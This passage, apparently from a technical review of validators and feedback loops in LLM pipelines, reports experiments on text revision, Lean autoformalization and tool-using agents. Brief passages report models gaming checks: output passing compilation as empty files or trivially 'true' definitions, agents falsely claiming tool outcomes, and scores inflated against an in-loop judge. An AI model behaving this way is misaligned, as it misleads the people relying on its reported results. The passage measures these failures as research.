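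If that information is what helped, there are cheaper ways to supply it. Giving the single Sonnet agent the official documentation raised its ERPNext score to 72.3% for one extra cent per task. Letting the agent keep notes from one task to the next raised the score by 5.3 points and cut the cost by 24%. The planner raised the score by 6.8 points but increased the cost by almost half.

A developer can also spend a fixed budget on a different model. A single agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.5% of all tasks at $0.09 each, while Sonnet with a planner completed 74.8% at $0.80 each. Holding the model fixed is the right way to measure what a planner adds, but a developer choosing a system should also compare the pipeline with a better or cheaper model working alone.

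### More from the same tokens

Computation doesn't explain every gain. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to check computer-generated websites where web agents practise. The raw sites had broken links, contradictory prices and buttons that did nothing. Only 48.6% of the practice tasks were feasible, meaning that a search found a sequence of actions that completed the task within a step limit.

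All the arms started from the same faulty sites. One arm used a single validator that checked for every kind of defect. The coordinated arm used four specialised validators. When one of them found a defect, the system reran only the validators responsible for related problems, and it repaired defects in order of their dependencies.

| Arm | Model calls per site | Tokens per site | Minutes per site | Feasible tasks |
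|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single validator | 8.1 | 41,800 | 12.0 | 70.4% |
| Five validators, majority vote | 40.0 | 207,400 | 35.0 | 79.6% |
| Coordinated, reduced budget | 8.3 | 42,500 | 11.5 | 87.4% |
| Coordinated, full budget | 22.6 | 116,400 | 18.0 | 94.8% |

The reduced version nearly matches the single validator in calls, tokens and time, so equalising budgets under any of the usual definitions would not remove its 17-point lead. It also did better than a majority vote that used five times as many tokens. The result still doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because the system includes ordinary program checks and its own search for feasible action sequences. That search also determines when the repair loop stops, which favours the coordinated arm on this measure. In an independent audit, a separately written search program found 92.9% of tasks feasible with the full version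 and 67.8% with the single validator. For the reduced version, Zhang and colleagues report only the share of tasks the system wrongly marked as feasible, which was 3.4%, compared with 6.8% for the single validator.

Feasibility means that a task can be completed, not that an agent will complete it. Rule-based repairs raised the feasible share from 48.6% to 53.2%, while the share of tasks that people completed fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. On the sites from the full version, where 94.8% of tasks were feasible, a small trained agent completed 58.7%. When Zhang and colleagues trained it without rewards for partial progress, it completed 42.6% on the same sites. They report no agent success rate for the reduced version, so it is unknown how much of the 17-point gain in feasibility would carry over to completed tasks.

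### A check that one model did not need

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested a check on the final state with three recent models. Each pair of runs used the same task, starting state, model and injected fault, and differed only in what the tools let the agent see or do. In these runs, a tool could report success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. With the check, the agent could look up the actual state before reporting to the user, instead of having to rely on the tool's report.

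Over 144 matched pairs, the check cut the share of runs that ended in a false claim about the outcome by 0.278 (95% interval 0.181 to 0.375). The effect differed greatly between models:

| Model | Reduction in the share of runs with a false claim |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.479 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence from the check and could use it, but gained nothing because it already worded its final reports cautiously enough to avoid the false claims. A cautious report may still be less useful to the user than a confirmed one, but a count of false claims doesn't measure that. The pooled figure of 0.278 isn't a good estimate for any of the three models.

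Wang measured the accuracy of the agent's report, so a lower rate of false claims doesn't mean that more tasks succeeded. Wang also put faults into the runs on purpose, so the effects apply only when such a fault occurs. If a tool misreported the outcome in 1% of real tasks, a reduction of 0.278 in the false-claim rate would prevent about three false claims per 1,000 tasks.

Other features in the same experiment helped all three models equally. When a connection dropped mid-operation, every run recovered if the tool let the agent resume, and none did otherwise. A model can learn to report more carefully, but it can't resume an operation if the tool doesn't allow it. Validators that supply something the model can't produce itself are therefore more likely to stay useful as models improve.

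A developer still has to measure a validator's value again for each new model, because changing the model can alter all five rates in the error formula. A stronger model makes fewer initial errors, but they may be harder to catch. It may also be better at revising. In the worked example, a new model with half the initial errors and the same other rates does worse with the validator than without it. If it also repairs 70% of the flagged wrong results instead of 50%, and breaks 10% of the flagged correct ones instead of 30%, the pipeline repairs 21 of 1,000 results and breaks 9.5. The net gain is then 11.5, compared with three for the old model. The new model's accuracy without the validator is the same in both cases, so the developer has to run it with and without the validator on the same tasks.

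## Text revision with perfect feedback: finding an error is not fixing it

Running a pipeline with and without its validator shows the net effect of checking. If the effect is small, the validator may have missed most errors, or the model may have failed to fix the ones it flagged. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) ruled out missed errors by using a validator that can't make a mistake. With this validator, the best of the 19 models succeeded 99.8% of the time and the worst 17.4%, averaged over three kinds of task.

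### A validator that is right by construction

The models write texts with requirements that a program can check exactly. After each draft, the program reports every requirement the text violates. The model then revises the text, given the task and all earlier drafts and reports. The loop ends when a draft meets every requirement or after eight revisions. The reports and the final scoring use the same rules, so in the error formula the catch rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero. A run can fail only if the model doesn't produce a correct text despite receiving correct reports.

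There are 480 tasks in each of three families:

- Exact length: the text must have a given number of words, between 10 and 500, and contain three to five specified words or phrases.
- Lexical: certain words must appear, in many tasks at a given position or at the end of a given sentence.
- Compositional: the text must have a given number of sentences, and must either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within length limits.

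The lexical and compositional tasks come from *COLLIE* (2023), a benchmark for writing under constraints. Each has a human-written solution, so all of them can be solved.

In this invented example, the task is to write a reminder of exactly 12 words that contains "invoice", "Friday" and "pay":

| Version | Text | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Please remember to send us the signed invoice by Friday so that we can pay you. | 16 words, target 12: remove 4 |
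| Revision 1 | Please send the signed invoice soon so that we can pay you. | "Friday" is missing |
| Revision 2 | Please send the signed invoice by Friday so we can pay you. | No violations |

The first revision corrects the length but drops a word from the draft. A model can act on every report and still fail if each correction introduces a new error.

### Results for 19 models

The first draft is the equivalent of one-shot generation. The table shows the percentage of tasks that selected models solved with the first draft and within eight revisions:

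| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Average after revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 | 69.0 |
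| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

Across all 19 models, final success averaged 42.2% on exact-length tasks, 47.3% on lexical tasks and 77.1% on compositional tasks. On exact-length tasks, no model got more than 7.3% of its first drafts right, so almost all the success came from revision. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 repaired nearly everything, so the paper's title describes weaker models better than the strongest ones.

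Larger models did not always revise better. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, did far better on exact length than Qwen3 32B, which is four times larger. The ranking also depended on the kind of error. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45.1 points on exact length but trailed it by 22.5 points on lexical tasks. A model's repair rate on one kind of error may therefore poorly predict its rate on another.

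Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often needed several revisions. It had solved 32.4% of the exact-length tasks after one revision and 84.3% after three, so a pipeline that allowed only one retry would have missed most of the gain. Other models got stuck. When Jiang and colleagues allowed up to 32 revisions on 144 selected failures, only 12 were solved, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

### Different models revising the same draft

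A model that writes better first drafts has less to fix, so its final success rate reflects both drafting and repair. To separate them, Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and three other models revise identical drafts for 240 exact-length tasks:

| Author of the draft | Success when Llama revises | Success when another model revises |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 17.1% (Qwen3 14B) |
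| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 33.8% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 12.9% (GLM-4 9B) |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% (Qwen3 14B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% (GLM-4 9B) |

Llama's lead ranges from 42.5 to 77.1 points. Both models in each comparison start from the same text with the same errors, so the gap can't come from differences in first-draft quality. Leaving out the few drafts that were already correct hardly changes the gap.

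The models kept their own prompt formats, and the format can affect results substantially. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.0% of the exact-length tasks with its native chat format and 47.7% with a plain-text one. A measured repair rate therefore applies to a model together with its prompt.

A simpler test shows how the weaker revisers went wrong. The models received fixed texts and a report with instructions to add or remove between 1 and 50 words. On 48 texts, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction about 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time, and half of its revisions left the word count unchanged.

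### Repeated drafts and dialogue history

Most failed runs repeated an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of the failed lexical runs and 90.2% of the failed compositional runs. About half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs, and 71% of the failed compositional runs, ended with the same draft three times in a row. Verma saw similar copying when small models repaired code with their failed program in their context.

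Jiang and colleagues tested whether the record of earlier attempts keeps a model stuck. They took 83 exact-length runs by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 by GLM-4 9B in which the model had just repeated a draft. They continued each run twice from the same draft and report, once with the full dialogue and once without the earlier rounds.

Removing the history made the next draft much more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. But final success rose only from 9 to 18 of the 83 Llama runs and from 4 to 10 of the 120 GLM runs. Chance could explain the Llama gain (p = 0.064). In tests of three other models on lexical and compositional tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition more likely. The removal changed final success by between −1.4 and +6.2 percentage points in eight of the nine model-task combinations, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

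The share of runs that end correct is a better measure than how often a model changes its output after a flag, which would have made the history reset look like a large improvement. All arms also need the same amount of history, because the amount changes how the reviser behaves even when the validator's reports are identical.

### How much the feedback adds

Jiang and colleagues tested neither revision without feedback nor resampling, so extra attempts could account for some of the gain. They can't account for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on exact length. If fresh drafts succeeded independently at the first-draft rate of 5.2%, nine of them would solve at most 38% of the tasks, compared with 99.6% in the feedback loop. On lexical tasks, the same model got 71.9% of its first drafts right, so a few fresh drafts might have done as well as revision.

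Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, did include an arm without feedback. Their 1,000 problems range from mathematics to law essays, and a judge, GPT-4.1, scores each answer against a checklist. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item. These are the pass rates for the first answer and the fifth:

| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, told which items it missed |
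|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Asking for another revision without feedback achieved almost nothing. The feedback located errors, but it also revealed grading criteria that weren't in the original question. Gemini reached 75.8% when it received the complete checklist instead of reports on its own answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing the criteria, and about 19 points from learning which ones the answer had missed.

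Correct feedback can also do harm. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) tested several ways of auditing specifications in Verus, a program verifier. Independent attempts produced a certified result in 59.0% of 144 cases. A revision loop with dummy feedback did so in 49.3%, and the same loop with real external feedback did so in 27.1%. The gap between the two loops shows that the content of the feedback, and not just the loop, caused much of the loss.

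When a language model writes the feedback, it is harder to tell whether the feedback or the solver caused a failure. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers and had it explain the errors in other models' answers. After up to ten rounds, accuracy had levelled off below what full use of the feedback would have allowed. Another model classified the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong, a step that is unnecessary when the validator is a program. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver not using good feedback, and up to 31% to poor feedback.

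### A ceiling for a better validator

Developers who know the correct results of their test tasks can add a perfect-validator arm to their evaluations. This arm keeps the same reviser but uses the answer key to determine what to flag. The result is the most a better validator could achieve with that reviser.

In this invented example, one-shot generation gets 300 of 1,000 tasks wrong. The real validator flags 60% of the wrong results and 10% of the correct ones. Revision repairs half of the flagged wrong results and breaks 10% of the flagged correct ones.

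| Arm | Repaired | Broken | Wrong after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-shot generation | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Real validator | 90 | 7 | 217 |
| Perfect validator, same reviser | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Real validator, reviser that repairs 80% | 144 | 7 | 163 |
| Perfect validator, reviser that repairs 80% | 240 | 0 | 60 |

The real pipeline ends with 67 more errors than the perfect-validator arm, all due to faulty detection. The reviser would have fixed 60 of them if the validator had flagged them, and the other seven were correct results that the reviser broke after false alarms. The remaining 150 errors in the real pipeline are due to faulty repair, and no validator could remove them without a better reviser. In this example, replacing the reviser helps almost as much as perfecting the validator and is probably easier.

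Running the perfect-validator arm is better than calculating its score from the measured rates, because the errors the real validator misses may be harder to repair than the ones it catches. The two validators should also give the same kind of report. Otherwise, the gap between them could partly reflect extra information in one validator's reports, such as the location of the error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models find the first faulty step in their reasoning and continue from just before it. The models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when they had gone back far enough to remove the error.

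Even with a perfect validator, some flagged answers would have ended up correct without its help. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) shows how to account for this. In one arm of the experiment, a program checked equations while a model was writing and interrupted it when one was false. In the other, the model wrote without interruptions, and its finished answers were checked the same way to see which ones the program would have flagged. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the check flagged just over half of the answers in both arms. Accuracy among flagged answers was 10.2 points higher with interruptions, and overall accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 62.4% without them.

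Whether detection or repair limits a pipeline depends on the task. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports that on multi-turn tool-call tasks from BFCL, a round of repair fixed 2% of invalid plans and damaged 4% of valid ones. A perfect validator would prevent the damage but still remove only 2% of the errors per round. In Polat and colleagues' chemistry pipeline, detection was the limit, because the model repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors when given the correct value. The validator caught fewer errors in the running pipeline than in stored answers, partly because the model didn't always restate a claim in a form the validator could check. A catch rate measured on stored outputs can therefore overstate the rate in a running pipeline.

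If errors persist because the model fails to repair them, the developer needs a model that uses feedback well, and ordinary benchmark scores may not identify such a model. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ten trial programming tasks to choose among four models. The models they chose by success in five independent attempts solved 70.8% of new tasks when given feedback. Choosing by success in three attempts with feedback raised this to 96.8%.

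The success rates for text revision don't carry over to operations on data, because changing a text's length by exactly seven words without losing a required phrase is a different skill from correcting a column name. Formal proofs are somewhat closer to data operations because each step depends on earlier ones. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), feedback from a proof checker raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7%, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Claude Opus. Of the 203 attempts that still had no accepted proof, 127 failed because the models hadn't fixed steps that the checker had rejected.

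For table operations, as for code, the repair rate will depend on how much the validator's message reveals about the fix. A list of valid column names nearly gives the correction, while a warning that a join has added rows doesn't show which column to use.

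## Translating mathematics into Lean: a full factorial test of compiler feedback

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Its compiler rejects invalid code, and the error messages often locate the fault. If checking helps anywhere, it should help a language model translate textbook theorems into Lean.

In this task, the model translates the statement of a theorem into Lean and leaves the proof blank. The compiler checks whether the statement is well formed, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it makes the same claim as the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. A Lean version that omits "nonempty" compiles, although it is false for the empty set. Another version says only that for every point y there is a point x where the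 function is at least as large as it is at y. This also compiles, but it is trivially true because x can be y itself.

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much three components contribute to faithful translation. It used 400 theorems, 100 each from textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. Most of the pipeline's gain came from the validator, unlike in most of the cases so far.

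### Eight arms from three components

GPT-5.2 wrote the translations in every arm, with or without access to each of these components:

- Draft translator: Herald, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Lean, supplies a draft that GPT-5.2 can edit or ignore.
- Compiler feedback: GPT-5.2 can compile its statement and read the error messages.
- Symbol search: GPT-5.2 can look up names and definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and search the web.

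A full factorial experiment tests every combination of components being on or off, so three components give 2³ = 8 arms. All the arms had the same instructions and differed only in the list of available tools, so the effect of better wording can't be mistaken for the effect of a tool. A translation counts as faithful if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge that it matches the original.

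| Translator | Feedback | Search | Compiles | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| – | – | – | 26.25% | 19.75% |
| Yes | – | – | 30.25% | 24.50% |
| – | – | Yes | 45.50% | 33.00% |
| Yes | – | Yes | 50.00% | 36.00% |
| – | Yes | – | 91.50% | 61.25% |
| Yes | Yes | – | 93.50% | 58.75% |
| – | Yes | Yes | 87.25% | 62.00% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 89.50% | 60.50% |

The arm with no tools is one-shot generation, which scored 19.75%. Compiler feedback alone raised the score to 61.25%. With all three components the score was 60.5%, so adding the translator and search together brought no further improvement.

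### Main effects, simple effects and interactions

The main effect of a component is the average score of the arms that have it minus the average score of the arms that don't. For feedback, this is

(61.25 + 58.75 + 62.00 + 60.50)/4 − (19.75 + 24.50 + 33.00 + 36.00)/4 = 32.3 points

The 95% interval for the effect of feedback is 28.7 to 35.9 points. The same calculation gives 6.8 points for search (3.6 to 10.0) and 0.9 for the translator (−2.1 to 4.0), though the translator's effect could be due to chance. Each main effect uses all 3,200 translations, so the factorial experiment gives three comparisons from the same runs. The effect of feedback ranged from about 19 points in topology to 53 in complex analysis.

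A simple effect is the effect of one component while another is held on or off. Without feedback, search adds 13.25 points if there is no translator and 11.5 if there is one, an average of 12.4. With feedback, it adds 0.75 and 1.75 points, an average of about 1.2. The difference between these two simple effects is the interaction between search and feedback:

1.25 − 12.375 = −11.1 points

A negative interaction means that each component helps less when the other is present. Adding search to this pipeline should raise the score by about 12 points if it has no compiler feedback, but by only about one if it does. The main effect of 6.8 points is the midpoint between these two very different gains.

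This is probably because search and compiler feedback supply some of the same information. Search looks up names in the same Lean installation that the compiler uses, and an error message about an unknown name gives part of what a lookup would. In the arms without the translator, adding search to feedback cut compiler calls from 1,496 to 1,050 on the 384 theorems with complete logs, but added 1,726 search calls.

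The translator shows a similar pattern. It adds 3.9 points without feedback and subtracts 2.0 points with it, an interaction of −5.9. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the draft may anchor the model to a poor formulation. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 227 statements from the same four textbooks. The interaction between search and feedback was almost unchanged, at −10.8 points (−17.2 to −4.4). For the translator and feedback, the interval ran from −10.1 to 0.9, so that interaction may not be real.

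### Removing one component at a time

Many ablation studies start with the full system and remove each component in turn. That takes only four of the eight arms here. The table compares the losses with the gains from adding each component to one-shot generation:

| Component | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the full system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feedback | 41.5 | 24.5 |
| Search | 13.25 | 1.75 |
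| Translator | 4.75 | −1.5 |
| Sum | 59.5 | 24.75 |

The full system beats one-shot generation by 40.75 points, and neither column adds up to that. A study that only removed components would find that search adds almost nothing, which is true only when feedback is present. It would also understate the effect of feedback, because search makes up for part of the loss when feedback is removed.

If the study also included one-shot generation, the 16-point shortfall would show that some components interact, but not which ones. Measuring the interaction between feedback and search requires arms with both, each alone, and neither, all using the same translator. Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over every order of adding the components, would divide the 40.75 points among the components but would not show this interaction.

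### Fresh drafts through the same compiler

Feedback also gives the model more attempts, and the experiment has no resampling control to account for this. An agent could take up to 24 steps, and the run ended as soon as a version compiled.

The feedback-only arm compiled about 3.9 versions per theorem. If each fresh draft of every theorem had a 26% chance of compiling, a control that stopped at the first success would get nearly all the theorems to compile, using an average of 3.8 drafts. Real theorems differ in difficulty, so the control would do worse, but the number of attempts alone could still explain the feedback-only arm's results.

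Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, ran this control on 186 textbook problems with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One-shot generation was faithful on 95 problems (51.1%). Allowing up to three retries guided by error messages raised the number to 131 (70.4%), and so did generating four fresh drafts and keeping the first that compiled. The compiler helped in both arms by identifying a usable draft, but the content of its messages made no measurable difference. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) had already reported gains of up to 18.4 points from sampling drafts, discarding those that failed to compile and choosing among the rest by agreement.

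The tie may not hold for GPT-5.2, whose first drafts compiled far less often than DeepSeek's (26% against 60%, on different problems). If a model lacks the right library name, it may generate the same wrong one in every fresh draft. An error message rules out the wrong name, though it may not supply the right one. Search alone raised GPT-5.2's compilation rate by 19 points, which suggests that missing library knowledge caused many of its failures. In the study by Dai and colleagues, 16 problems failed under every method because the drafts used plausible names that Mathlib doesn't contain.

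A test on Lean proofs, where the model has to prove a given statement, also leaves the value of the messages open. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, had a small model propose several candidates for each proof step, and passed failed candidates with their error messages to a repair model. These are three of their arms, on 1,990 theorems:

| Candidates per step | Repairs per failed candidate | Theorems proved | Average time |
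|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1 | 33.5% | 192 s |
| 8 | 0 | 34.8% | 201 s |
| 8 | 1 | 38.7% | 367 s |

Eight candidates without repair did slightly better than five with it, for about the same average time. Deng and colleagues prefer to compare arms with the same number of candidates under a fixed time limit per theorem, since timeouts distort the averages. In that comparison, one repair gained 2.8 points with eight candidates and a 600-second limit. But the arm without repair couldn't use its spare time to try more candidates. The repair model was also larger than the one proposing the steps, so new proposals from the larger model might have helped too. The first repair accounted for 84% to 96% of the gain from three repairs, so a developer who uses repair can probably stop after one.

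### More translations compile, but a smaller share are faithful

In the April experiment, 75% of the one-shot translations that compiled were faithful (79 of 105), compared with 67% of those that compiled with feedback alone (245 of 366). The model could be changing the meaning of theorems to satisfy the compiler, but the faithful share could also fall without any translation getting worse.

The theorems that compile on the first attempt are probably the easier ones. Feedback added 261 compiling translations and 166 faithful ones. If the original 105 kept their quality, 64% of the added translations were faithful, and including them lowers the average. This is a selection effect, because the two percentages describe different sets of theorems.

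The follow-up tracked individual statements, so it can test this explanation. With feedback, 90 statements gained a faithful translation and eight lost one. The share of compiling translations that were faithful fell from 83% (45 of 54) to 63% (127 of 203). It would still have fallen to 67% if none of the eight had been lost. Those losses therefore account for only about four of the 21 points, and some of them may be ordinary variation between runs.

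Many of the newly compiling translations were wrong, perhaps because the theorems were too hard for the model or because the model lost the right meaning while fixing errors. Dai and colleagues can separate these explanations because they also judged the meaning of drafts that didn't compile. In 61 cases, the one-shot draft had the right meaning but failed to compile. Retries with error messages turned 23 of these drafts into faithful translations and only one into a translation that compiled with the wrong meaning. So that model, at least, rarely lost the right meaning while fixing errors.

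Compiler feedback may not explain every gain. For fourteen problems, the one-shot translation compiled but had the wrong meaning, while the retry arm's translation was faithful. The compiler has no error to report for a translation that compiles, so the retry arm must have started from a different first draft.

### When the validator and the scorer overlap

As in the code-repair studies, the check that guides the loop is also part of the success criterion. Requiring compilation is reasonable, because a statement that doesn't compile is useless in Lean. But if the experiment had scored compilation alone, the main effect of feedback would have been 52.4 points instead of 32.3. The other 20 points come from translations that compile but aren't judged faithful.

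*Beyond Correctness* (2026) shows how poorly compilation can work as the only criterion for success. In the first run, all five outputs that counted as successes were empty files. The developers then required at least one real declaration, and the model defined a mathematical concept simply as "true". After they tightened the instructions, the model wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem.

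Overlap causes the same problem outside mathematics. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had models translate task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The pipeline accepted a problem if it parsed, fitted the rules of its domain, had a valid plan and passed a judge. Otherwise the model got feedback and up to two more attempts. Afterwards, the researchers compared the result with a reference problem that the loop never used. These are the results when the prompt included one worked example:

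| Model | Classical problems: accepted | Classical problems: equivalent to reference | Problems with time or quantities: accepted | Problems with time or quantities: match reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.3% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.7% |

The stronger models closed the gap on the classical problems but not on the harder ones. The last column doesn't measure the error rate on the harder problems, because the reference match is strict and a generated problem can differ from the reference and still be right. Some mismatches are real errors, though. One description asked for a plan that minimized how often a rover recharged, but the generated problem left out that objective. It still parsed, had a valid plan and passed the judge.

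How useful repair looks also depends on the score. Without a worked example, repair raised GPT-4.1 mini's acceptance rate on the harder problems from 35% to 50%, but reference matches stayed at zero.

A judge inside the loop can cause an even larger discrepancy. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, translated 300 competition problems into Lean, with informal solutions available to the model. They scored the results with the judge that gave feedback in the loop and with a separate one:

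| Feedback | Compiles and passes the loop's judge | Compiles and passes the outside judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Compiler | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Compiler and judge | 96.3% | 76.3% |

Adding the judge's feedback raised that judge's score by 23 points but the outside judge's score by only two, a gain of six problems that could be chance. Most of the improvement was specific to the judge that gave the feedback. The 20-point gain from compiler feedback, by contrast, persisted when the outside judge scored the translations. Hirtz and colleagues also tested each kind of feedback with the translation split into four stages, which changed the outside judge's score by less than two points in every case.

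An outside scorer can have its own biases. Dai and colleagues scored the same translations with Claude Opus 4.7 and with a program that compares each statement's structure with a reference. Feedback raised the share rated faithful from 51.1% to 70.4% in Claude's scoring, but the share stayed at 44.1% in the program's. Satisfying the compiler often meant restructuring a statement without changing its meaning, and the program penalized that.

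### Checking the scorer

In the April experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the translations and was also one of the two judges. It didn't judge meaning inside the loop, so it couldn't use the judge's verdicts to revise its translations, but it may misread a theorem in the same way when translating and when judging. In almost every arm, the second judge, Gemini, accepted at least 97% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. This agreement is limited reassurance, since the two models' errors may be correlated.

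A Lean expert then reviewed 138 translations that the judges had accepted and agreed that 135 (97.8%) were faithful. The expert could see the judges' scores. The sample contained no rejected translations, so the review couldn't show how often the judges rejected correct work.

In the follow-up, three reviewers who didn't know the judges' scores examined all 67 of the full agent's translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges. A majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 of the rejections and found the other 13 translations faithful. On a random sample from another system, Aristotle, the automatic criterion matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases.

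The criterion is therefore stricter than people, but this can't explain the full agent's 38-point lead. The 13 wrong rejections lowered the full agent's score by 5.7 points. The one-shot arm had only nine compiling translations that failed the judges, so accepting all nine would add at most four points to its score.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the share of faithful translations rose from about 28% in one pass to 65.5% with all three components. They ran these two models only with every component or none, so the results show the combined effect of the components and can't isolate the effect of compiler feedback. These results therefore don't establish their conclusion that feedback dominates regardless of the model.

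Newer models produce far fewer translations that fail to compile. In October 2026, the team had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the follow-up's 227 statements in one pass. Their translations compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of each model's output, compared with 57.7% for the older agent with all its tools. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen the statements in training. A loop that stops at the first successful compilation could act on only the 4% to 6% of statements that fail to compile, so it could add at most about six points.

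## Question answering, classification and robot tasks: decomposition with and without checking

In the Lean experiment, every tool worked with or without the others, so the researchers could run all eight combinations. Planners and validators are often harder to separate, because many validators check something that only a planner produces. With decomposition and checking each on or off, a complete comparison needs four arms:

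| | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Without decomposition | One-shot generation | One-shot generation, then a check of the output |
| With decomposition | Separate steps that nothing checks | The full pipeline |

Few studies run all four. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, split classification questions into smaller judgments that a program combines. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a planner that writes the checks for its own steps. *DynaHarness* (2026) describes a robot controller that can change its plan during a task. Only the small pilot by Afoud and Wu, on questions that require four linked facts, has a result in every cell:

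| Task and measure | Neither | Decomposition only | Checking only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-based classification, F1 score | 75.2 | 70.1 | – | 79.8 |
| School arithmetic, problems solved | 90.0% | 57.2% | – | 93.6% |
| Four-fact questions, correct runs out of ten | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Robot tasks, episodes completed | – | 63.9% | – | 74.0% |

Decomposition alone never beat the "neither" arm, and in two rows it did clearly worse. In the arithmetic and four-fact rows, the "neither" arm is an agent that calls tools in a loop, so it isn't strictly one-shot generation. In every row, the last column differs from the others in more than the checking.

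### Splitting a classification into predicates

One of Sadowski and Chudziak's three tasks is to decide whether evidence is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. For example, a witness's testimony that Susan told her Tom was in town is hearsay if it is offered to prove that Tom was in town. The other two tasks are to decide whether a scientific abstract describes a method being applied to a given problem, and whether a statement about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria.

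In the full system, a model first picks out the relevant parts of the text, such as the statement and the legal issue. It then answers yes or no to a set of predicates, such as whether someone made the statement outside court. A program called a reasoner then applies the rule that the evidence is hearsay if all the conditions hold. In the ablation, the model answers the same predicates but makes the final decision itself in one more call. The one-shot arm uses few-shot prompting, where the model sees four or five solved examples and answers directly.

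Eleven models each classified 94 test items per task. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds. These are the averages over all models and tasks:

| Arm | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Few-shot prompting | 78.4% | 85.3% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.6% | 85.7% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
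| Predicates, model decides | 73.6% | 77.7% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| Predicates, reasoner decides | 80.0% | 79.4% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| Paired predicates, model decides | 76.4% | 79.8% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| Paired predicates, reasoner decides | 77.4% | 81.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% |

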